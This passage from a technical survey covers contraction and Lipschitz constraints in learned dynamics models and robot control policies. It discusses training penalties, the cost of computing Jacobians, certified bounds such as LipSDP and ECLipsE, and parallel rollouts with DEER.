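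This stretching makes recurrent networks hard to train, because the gradient over a rollout contains the product of its Jacobians, which grows as fast as small errors do. For the map above, the product over 40 steps is typically about a trillion. Jonas Mikhaeil, Zahra Monfared and Daniel Durstewitz discussed this difficulty in 2022. Constraining the network to keep its gradients small would also remove the chaos.

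One remedy is to limit the growth during training only. Generalised teacher forcing, which Florian Hess and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the network's state at each step of training sequences with a mixture of a share α from the data and 1 − α from the network. This multiplies every Jacobian in the product by 1 − α. For the map above, α = 0.5 cancels the average growth of 2 per step, and α = 0.75 cancels even the steepest slope of 4. After training, the engineer switches the forcing off and the network runs freely with its stretching intact, so the finished model doesn't have to contract. However, a large α hides the network's accumulated errors from the loss.

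Janvier and Meunier also tested their penalties on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of a flame front. They trained on two-step pieces and simulated 640 steps. Here the size penalty did stabilise the rollouts, but Jacobian matching with accelerations estimated from the data gave the lowest trajectory error, ahead of the version that used the true equation.

They suggest that the estimated values are smoother and easier to learn. The numerical solver may be another reason. On their 256-point grid, the shortest waves of the true equation decay at a rate of about 25,000 per unit of time. With steps of 0.2, their solver becomes unstable when a decay rate exceeds about 14. A model with the exact Jacobian would blow up in that solver, so a usable model has to be less steep than the true equation, and a size penalty pushes it in that direction.

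### Convergence as a reward

Enforcing stability can make a policy perform worse on its task. Stable-BC's penalty can conflict with finishing the task, and in tests without noise, DeCIL scored below behaviour cloning on two of three tasks. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, try to reduce this conflict by using contraction in the reward instead of imposing it as a condition at every state.

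Their method, CARL, trains a contraction metric M with a learned dynamics model, and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 / (1 + δᵀMδ)

where δ is the difference between the robot's state and a moving reference. The reward is 1 on the reference and falls towards 0 far from it. The policy can let the error grow for a moment if this lowers the total error later.

How much it can do so depends on the discount factor γ. Let the cost C be 1 minus the reward, and suppose that some policy multiplies the cost by at most q at every step, from any state. Its total discounted cost is then at most C/(1 − γq), and the optimal policy's total cost V can't be higher. Since V includes the current cost and γ times the next one, the next cost is at most

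qC/(1 − γq)

This is below C if γ is below 1/q − 1, and Cho and colleagues prove exponential convergence under that condition. For larger γ, they prove only that the error eventually goes to zero. With their target contraction rate of 0.5 per second and ten steps per second, as on their wheeled robot, q is at least 0.905, so the threshold is at most 0.105. Training with such a small γ optimizes the policy for little beyond the next step, and their experiments use γ = 0.99 instead.

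The same assumptions give a stronger result. Along the optimal trajectory, V equals C plus γ times the next V, and C is at least (1 − γq)V. Subtracting shows that the next V is at most qV, for any γ. So the cost after t steps is at most qᵗ/(1 − γq) times the initial cost, and convergence is exponential for every discount factor. What γ changes is the possible overshoot. For q = 0.905 and small errors, the bounds are:

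| Discount factor γ | Largest possible overshoot of the tracking error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times |
| 0.5 | 1.35 times |
| 0.9 | 2.3 times |
| 0.99 | 3.1 times |

These distances are measured in the metric M, whose eigenvalues may range from 0.1 to 10, so the overshoot in Euclidean distance can be up to another ten times larger. All of this applies to the optimal policy, which reinforcement learning only approximates.

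Cho and colleagues compared CARL with C3M, which trains a policy to satisfy the contraction condition at sampled states, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same reward but with the Euclidean distance. The table gives the accumulated tracking error relative to the initial error, so lower is better:

| Method | Car | Planar aircraft | Drone near the ground | Quadrotor |
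|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3M | 1.06 | 29.6 | 2.63 | 6.97 |
| PPO | 1.56 | 12.7 | 2.64 | 5.84 |
| CARL | 1.07 | 7.49 | 2.47 | 5.55 |

CARL was clearly better on the planar aircraft, and the differences on the last two systems are within the confidence intervals. C3M depends much more on the learned dynamics than CARL does. When the model was trained only on data from near the reference trajectories, C3M's error on the car rose from 1.06 to 10.8, while CARL's rose from 1.07 to 1.47. CARL uses the learned model only to train the metric, and its policy learns by trial and error in a simulator.

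The comparison with C3M is slightly biased toward CARL, because CARL and PPO receive several future points of the reference trajectory and C3M receives only the current one. The comparison with PPO is fairer and suggests that the learned metric helps on the car and the planar aircraft.

### Policies that cannot react sharply

Walking robots trained by reinforcement learning often shake, because the policy reacts strongly to tiny changes in its sensor readings. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, adds a penalty on the average of

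‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

which measures how quickly the probability of an action changes with the state. Suppose the policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a mean action with Jacobian J. The gradient is then Jᵀ times the noise, divided by σ². Averaging its squared length, as for DeCIL's denoising loss, gives

‖J‖_F² / σ²

The penalty limits the policy's slope, but its strength depends on the noise. For the same slope, the penalty is 25 times as large at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 1. If the policy becomes less random during training, the penalty therefore constrains it more tightly, unless the engineer lowers the penalty's weight. Because the penalty is an average over visited states, it doesn't set a hard limit on the slope. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) sets one by normalising every layer of the policy network.

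A hard limit can make balancing impossible. Treat a standing humanoid as an upside-down pendulum with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ankles. If θ is its lean in radians and the policy controls the angular acceleration a, then

θ̈ = 10.9θ + a

where 10.9 is gravity divided by the height. A policy that depends only on θ and its rate of change can keep the robot upright only if it responds to a lean with a slope of more than 10.9. Below that, no amount of training helps. Above it, a steeper policy resists pushes better and amplifies sensor noise more. For a steady push of 0.5 rad/s² and a sensor error of 0.01 radians:

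| Slope of the policy | Lean under the push | Change in action due to sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | falls over | 0.10 rad/s² |
| 12 | 26° | 0.12 rad/s² |
| 20 | 3.1° | 0.20 rad/s² |
| 50 | 0.7° | 0.50 rad/s² |

In this example, a slope of 20 is a reasonable compromise, and a limit only slightly above the threshold is almost as bad as one below it. Real humanoids can also take a step, and their joint controllers supply some of the stiffness, so the threshold for the policy itself may be lower.

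The Lipschitz limit can differ by direction. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid work mainly aimed to reduce oscillation and typically applied a single limit to all directions. Separate limits would let a policy react strongly when the robot tips over and gently when someone moves its arm.

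## What does it cost to compute Jacobians and Lipschitz constants?

Methods that train a network to contract, or check that it does, need its Jacobian with respect to the state. Computing this takes little compute for a drone with ten state variables, but for a model that predicts camera images, the Jacobians for a few dozen images can fill the memory of a large GPU.

### Counting the passes

Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes exact derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer. One forward-mode pass gives one column of the Jacobian (the response of every output to one input), and one reverse-mode pass gives one row (the response of one output to every input). Either way, a model with n state variables needs n passes for its n-by-n Jacobian, and each pass takes a few times as much computation as running the model once. Finding the Jacobian's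 eigenvalues then takes a multiple of n³ operations, often 10n³ or more.

The simulated robot arms of MetaWorld have a state of 39 numbers. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168:

| | Robot state | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation passes | 39 | 21,168 |
| Entries in the Jacobian | 1,521 | 448 million |
| Memory in 32-bit form | 6 kB | 1.8 GB |
| n³ | 59,000 | 9.5 trillion |

An exact penalty requires all this at every training state. For a batch of 256 states, the Jacobians take 1.6 MB for the robot and 459 GB for the images. Training must also differentiate the penalty, which requires storing intermediate results from every pass.

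A policy that takes an image as input and outputs four motor forces has a Jacobian with only four rows, so four reverse passes compute it exactly, and it fits in 0.34 MB. The Jacobian of a model that maps a whole image to the next one takes much more computation and memory.

A contraction metric adds computation, because a network that outputs M(x) must produce 780 numbers for the robot and 224 million for the image. Computing Ṁ takes only one forward pass, because it is a derivative only in the direction the state moves.

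### Estimates that skip the matrix

Most penalties use one number from the Jacobian, such as its spectral norm. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Jacobian by a vector without forming the matrix. A forward-mode pass gives Jv, the response to a small change in the direction v, and a reverse-mode pass gives Jᵀw.

Power iteration uses these products to find the spectral norm. It starts from a random vector v of length 1, computes w = Jv and then Jᵀw, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that J stretches most, and the length of Jv approaches the spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has norm 2.118. Starting from (1, 0), the first estimate is 0.5. The next vector is (0.24, 0.97), which gives an estimate of 2.118, correct to three decimals.

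The number of rounds depends mainly on how much larger the largest stretch is than the next largest. If the image model's Jacobian stretched one direction by 1 and every other direction by 0.9, about 35 rounds would typically bring the estimate within 0.1 per cent. Those rounds would take 70 products, compared with 21,168 passes.

The estimate approaches the spectral norm of J from below, because J stretches no vector by more than that norm. Stopping early therefore makes a model look more contracting than it is.

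For continuous-time models, the number to compute is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2αM. *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (Pouladi, 2026) proposes power iteration for this too, but contains no completed experiments. Plain power iteration can miss a positive eigenvalue (see the section on training penalties), but adding a large enough multiple of the identity fixes this. If the eigenvalues are −5 and 0.5, adding 5 times the identity gives 0 and 5.5. The iteration then finds 5.5, and subtracting 5 gives 0.5.

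Power iteration can fail for the eigenvalue penalty of Stable-BC, which uses the eigenvalues of a nonsymmetric matrix. These eigenvalues can be complex, as they are for the damped spring, and the iteration then rotates without converging. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part can be used instead and takes less compute, but requiring it to be negative is a stricter condition, which the spring fails in the Euclidean distance.

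The Frobenius norm takes even less computation to estimate. If the entries of a vector η are chosen at random to be +1 or −1, the average of ‖Jη‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J, which is the squared Frobenius norm. For the matrix above, η = (1, 1) gives 6.5 and η = (1, −1) gives 2.5. The other two choices only reverse the signs and give the same values, so the average is 4.5 = 0.25 + 4 + 0.25. An estimate from a single random vector can be far off, but the errors average out over many states and training steps. DeCIL's denoising loss relies on the same identity.

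One probe can be enough in practice. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) trained a classifier of handwritten digits (784 pixels) with a Frobenius penalty estimated from one probe. This classifier and an ordinary network both met the required accuracy of at least 98 per cent, and adversarial changes to the images fooled the penalised classifier less often.

In high dimensions, the Frobenius norm is a poor test of contraction. A model that halves every distance in the 21,168-dimensional image space has spectral norm 0.5 but Frobenius norm 73. A Frobenius norm below 1 would guarantee contraction, but it would also require the model to shrink vectors in a typical direction to less than a hundredth of their length. So in practice the Frobenius penalty only makes the network smoother.

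The other way to reduce the computation is to compress the image. If an encoder reduces it to a code of ten numbers, as in one of the Stable-BC experiments, the latent Jacobian has 100 entries and its eigenvalues can be computed exactly and quickly. But contraction then concerns distances between codes. An encoder that gave every image the same code would make all these distances zero, which looks like perfect contraction. More realistically, an encoder may drop an object's velocity because a single frame doesn't show it, and two scenes with the same code can then evolve differently. A guarantee in metres therefore needs both a Lipschitz constant for the decoder and a code that contains everything that affects the future.

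### Bounds that hold for every state

All of these estimates apply only to the sampled states. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant covers every state and can be computed from the weights alone.

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' spectral norms, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the "trivial bound". Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it only requires power iteration on each weight matrix. It can be very loose. For example, if one layer sets the second of two numbers to zero and the next layer sets the first to zero, the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. Each layer has norm 1, though, so the bound is 1.

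Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, a 2018 result that Xu and Sivaranjani credit to Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, each pattern of active and inactive neurons gives a different linear map, and sixty neurons allow up to about 10¹⁸ patterns. Exact methods use mixed-integer programming or repeatedly split the input region, but their running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

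LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, lies between these extremes. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is never negative, which the product bound does not. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. This bound would hold even if the activations could have slopes anywhere between −1 and 1.

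To use that fact, let two inputs differ by Δ, and let the outputs of the two neurons differ by w₁ and w₂. Since the slopes lie between 0 and 1, neither w₁(Δ − w₁) nor w₂(−Δ − w₂) can be negative. Now

Δ² − (w₁ + w₂)² = (Δ − w₁ + w₂)² + 2w₁(Δ − w₁) + 2w₂(−Δ − w₂)

The terms on the right cannot be negative, so the change in output, w₁ + w₂, is at most Δ in size. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, which is its exact value. LipSDP searches for suitable weights on the products (here both are 2) using semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over positive semidefinite matrices.

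The weights must form a diagonal matrix, with one weight per neuron. The original paper also allowed full matrices, but that version has known counterexamples, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only diagonal ones.

LipSDP scales poorly with depth because its matrix covers all the layers at once. For networks with 60 neurons per layer, Xu and Sivaranjani measured 28 seconds at 10 layers and 417 seconds at 25. The time grew by a factor of 15 for 2.5 times as many layers, which fits a cubic law, although they describe the growth as exponential in depth. Syed and Hu describe the method's running time as polynomial.

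### Faster bounds, and how loose they are

*ECLipsE* (2024), an earlier method by Xu and Sivaranjani, replaces the large program with small ones that it solves layer by layer. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, picks the weights of each layer by a formula instead. Its bound for the |x| network is √2, between the product bound of 2 and the exact value of 1.

Syed and Hu generalise the formula with a factor c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. For the |x| network the bound becomes √(2/c), so it approaches the exact value as c approaches 2. For real networks nobody knows the best c in advance. Setting c = 1.3 was better than c = 1 on three-layer digit classifiers but worse on deep random networks. Taking the best of their formulas improved on ECLipsE-Fast by about 3 to 9 per cent in most of their tests.

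That is modest next to the gap that remains. The table gives bounds and times from Xu and Sivaranjani for two networks with random weights. They ran these methods on a laptop processor:

| Method | 25 layers of 60 neurons | Time | 70 layers of 120 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 106,596 | – | 8 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.6 s |
| ECLipsE | 34 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
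| LipSDP | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 | 1,604 s |
| Local bound | 0.002 | 36 s | 4,764 | 1,431 s |

For the larger network, LipSDP had to be run on ten layers at a time and the results multiplied. LipDiff tries to save memory by rewriting the semidefinite program as an eigenvalue problem and solving it on a graphics processor, but its bounds were higher than the plain product of the layers' norms for every network with 50 or more layers.

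The local bound in the last row comes from their 2025 method and holds only within a ball of radius 1 around one input. Within that ball, the input to each neuron stays in a known range. A ReLU has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. The method tracks these ranges from layer to layer and uses the tighter slope bounds in the program.

The certified bound depends strongly on the size of the ball. For a network with 5 layers of 128 neurons, it was 9.2 for radius 1, 0.95 for radius 1/25 and 0.235 for radius 1/625. The Jacobian at the centre had norm 0.235, and the product bound was 67. For a network with 60 such layers, the certified bound was 10¹⁴ for radius 1 and 0.00003 for radius 1/25. These networks had random weights, and trained ones may behave differently.

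*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the fast bounds in stability conditions for feedback loops, which also involve the dynamics. Simply adding a policy's Lipschitz constant to that of the dynamics can fail to prove stability, even if both constants are exact. Take a toy system whose next state is 1.2x + a, with the policy a = 1 − 0.7x. The sum gives a closed-loop bound of 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, but the true closed loop multiplies the gap between two trajectories by 0.5 at each step. The bound is loose because the Lipschitz constant gives the size of the policy's response but not its direction, which here opposes the growth of the state. A proof that a policy stabilises an unstable system therefore has to bound the closed-loop Jacobian as a whole.

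### Proving contraction over a region

Let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of the contraction matrix Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2αM at the state x. The system contracts on a region if h is at most 0 everywhere in it. The oldest way to prove this is to check h on a grid. If h has Lipschitz constant L_h and every state in the region lies within τ of a grid point, then h is at most 0 throughout the region whenever it is at most −L_hτ at every grid point.

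The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) reports a median ratio of 0.0057 between the available margin and L_h in a two-dimensional example. If this ratio stayed the same in higher dimensions, a suitable grid would need 250,000 points in two dimensions, 240 billion in four and 4 × 10¹⁷ in six. At a billion points per second, the six-dimensional grid would take 13 years. The figures for four and six dimensions are extrapolations, and the ratio may well change with the dimension.

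Preciado's method alternates between training a metric and verifying it, which is known as counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner proposes a metric, a verifier checks it over the whole region, and any points where the check fails go into the training data for the next round. The method takes the dynamics as given, so it has no policy to train.

A valid metric can still fail the check. On a grid with 121 points per side, the verifier required a margin of more than 0.05, but the training loss dropped to zero once the margin reached 0.05, so 19 of 20 runs stalled there. Raising the training margin to match the verifier's made the metrics steeper, which increased L_h and therefore the required margin, and all 20 runs diverged. With 2,001 points per side (four million in total), 19 of 20 runs ended in a proof, after a median of two rounds of retraining. A metric from a network with six hidden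 neurons needed 64 million points, and 13 of 20 runs succeeded.

The verifier can divide the region into boxes instead of using a uniform grid, bound the contraction matrix on each box, and split a box in two only if its bounds are inconclusive. For three metrics that had already passed on the grid, this reduced the checking time from about 3 seconds to 0.12 seconds or less. In three dimensions, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with a median of about 10,000 boxes, and the other 9 reached the limit on the number of boxes.

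Preciado also tested a standard model of two connected electrical generators with two state variables. All 20 runs succeeded on the smallest region, where both variables stay within 0.25 of their equilibrium. No run succeeded when this limit was 0.5 or 0.75. Rechecking the final metrics with eight times as many boxes added only two successes, both at 0.5.

Preciado's control experiments weaken the case for the more elaborate parts of the method. On the smallest region, training on a fixed set of points without feeding back failures also succeeded in all 20 runs, and a fixed two-by-two matrix, with no learning, was a valid metric.

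A proved margin can also absorb an error in the model. Preciado fitted a polynomial model to simulated trajectories and certified it with a margin of 0.005. The model's error and the error's slope were each at most 0.0005, and together they used up 95 per cent of the margin, mostly because of the slope. The real system still contracted, at almost exactly the rate certified for the model. But Preciado could compute the error's slope only because the true equations were known.

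### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic bounds a matrix over a box by replacing each number with a range. If a lies in [1, 2] and b in [−1, 3], then a + b lies in [0, 5]. Passing ranges through every operation of a network gives a range that contains every possible output. The ranges are often wider than necessary because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent. For x in [0, 1], it gives x − x the range [−1, 1] instead of exactly 0.

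Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce this effect by rearranging the contraction condition. With one state variable and M = Θ², the contraction matrix is the single number

2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ²

where c is the contraction rate. Suppose Θ lies in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], and c = 0.5. Evaluating the terms separately gives a range of [−5.75, 1.5], which proves nothing. The same expression written as 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)) gives [−5, 0], which proves contraction. With more state variables they use the corresponding form, which is not symmetric, and their method propagates linear bounding functions, which are tighter than plain intervals.

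The result is a matrix whose entries each have a range. The remaining task is to find the largest eigenvalue its symmetric part can have as the entries vary within those ranges. For a given vector v, the worst choice sets the entry in row i and column j to its upper limit if vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign, and to its lower limit if their signs differ. This choice depends only on the signs of v's coordinates, so 2ⁿ sign patterns cover every case. For example, if both diagonal entries are −1 and both off-diagonal entries lie between −0.8 and 0.8, the equal-sign and opposite-sign patterns both give a largest eigenvalue of −0.2, so every matrix in the range passes.

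For their quadrotor, which needs 1,024 patterns, they split the region into 100 boxes by the drone's two tilt angles. This gives about 100,000 small eigenvalue problems per training step, which a GPU solves in parallel. The region covers positions within 10 metres of its centre along each axis, speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. The policy and the metric each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 10,479 steps, starting with a region a hundredth of the full size and enlarging it whenever the loss reached zero.

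| Method | State variables | Runs that ended in a proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preciado, grid, polynomial metric | 2 | 19 of 20 | about 1 s per round |
| Preciado, grid, neural metric | 2 | 13 of 20 | about 13 s per round |
| Preciado, boxes, polynomial metric | 3 | 11 of 20 | about 10,000 boxes |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | the one run they report | 644 s in total |

The comparison is uneven because Harapanahalli and colleagues train the policy as well as the metric, so they can change the closed loop to make it easier to certify. They also train directly on the certified bound, which favors networks whose ranges stay narrow, while Preciado trains on sampled points and applies the bounds afterwards.

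The number of sign patterns doubles with each added state variable. Twenty variables give about a million patterns per box, and the 39-variable MetaWorld state gives about 550 billion. These methods are far from being able to prove contraction for a model of images.

### Are Jacobian penalties intractable?

Jacobian penalties can be computed with few passes even when the state is large. A random probe adds one Jacobian-vector product per training state and power iteration adds a few dozen, whether the state has 39 numbers or 21,168. The gradient of the penalty needs a further backward pass through these products, so a training step with one probe probably takes a few times as much compute as one without a penalty. Researchers who avoid these penalties, as Shen and colleagues do with DeCIL, often justify this by the compute needed when the state is large. That is true of the exact eigenvalues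 of an image model, which would take an impractical 21,168 passes for every training state, but not of penalties in general.

Estimating the penalty also loses less than it may seem, because even an exact penalty is computed only at the recorded states. A more serious problem is that the estimate may measure the wrong quantity, as the Frobenius norm does for a model that halves all distances.

Certification is the step that takes too much computation, even with only a few dozen state variables. Architectures that contract for any weights avoid this computation, but their guarantee covers only the model.

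### Contracting models run faster in parallel

Contraction can also save computation. A rollout of T steps normally runs one step at a time because each step depends on the previous state, so a GPU speeds it up very little.

An algorithm called DEER starts instead from a guess of the whole trajectory and corrects all of it together. If the current guess for the state at step t is sₜ, the corrected guess s′ₜ satisfies

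s′ₜ = f(sₜ₋₁) + Jₜ(s′ₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₁)

where Jₜ is the Jacobian of f at sₜ₋₁. This is Newton's method applied to the trajectory. The processor can evaluate f and its Jacobians at all steps simultaneously. What remains is a linear recursion, and linear steps combine in pairs. Applying s → A₁s + b₁ and then s → A₂s + b₂ is the same as applying s → A₂A₁s + (A₂b₁ + b₂). Pairs combine into fours and fours into eights, so with enough processors the time for one correction grows with log T.

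The approach saves time only if a few corrections are enough. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, show that the number needed depends on the largest Lyapunov exponent. If the exponent is negative, and the overshoot doesn't grow with the trajectory length T, the number of corrections grows with log T and the total time with (log T)².

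The algorithm looks for mismatches between successive states, so it can miss large errors when the dynamics are chaotic. A trajectory with a tiny error in its first state can follow the dynamics exactly from then on, leaving almost no mismatches to find, and still end up far from the true trajectory. If the dynamics are contracting, a trajectory with small mismatches must be close to the true one.

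Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on nine chaotic systems with 30,000 steps each. They also ran an observer for each system, a contracting model that reconstructs the system's state from measurements. The table shows three of the nine:

| System | Exponent of the system | Corrections | Exponent of its observer | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
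| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

In tests with recurrent networks on a data-centre GPU, DEER was about ten times faster than running the steps in order when the exponent was negative, and about ten times slower when the network was chaotic. The system doesn't have to contract everywhere. A simulated particle moving randomly between two valleys passed through an expanding region at each crossing, but its overall exponent was slightly negative, and the number of corrections still grew more slowly than the number of steps.

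They therefore recommend designing recurrent models to be stable from the start, like the architectures that contract for any weights. They cite a concurrent project in which Federico Danieli and colleagues limited the weight norms of a nonlinear recurrent model and used DEER to train it as a language model with seven billion parameters.

DEER stores one Jacobian per time step, which for 30,000 steps takes about 180 MB of memory with a 39-number state and 54 terabytes with the image. Approximate versions need less memory but more corrections. The speed-up also applies only when all the inputs are known in advance, as in training on recorded sequences or simulating a policy inside a model. A robot in operation can't use it because it has to wait for each new observation, and a planner that looks 15 steps ahead, like the *SkyJEPA* controller, would gain little.
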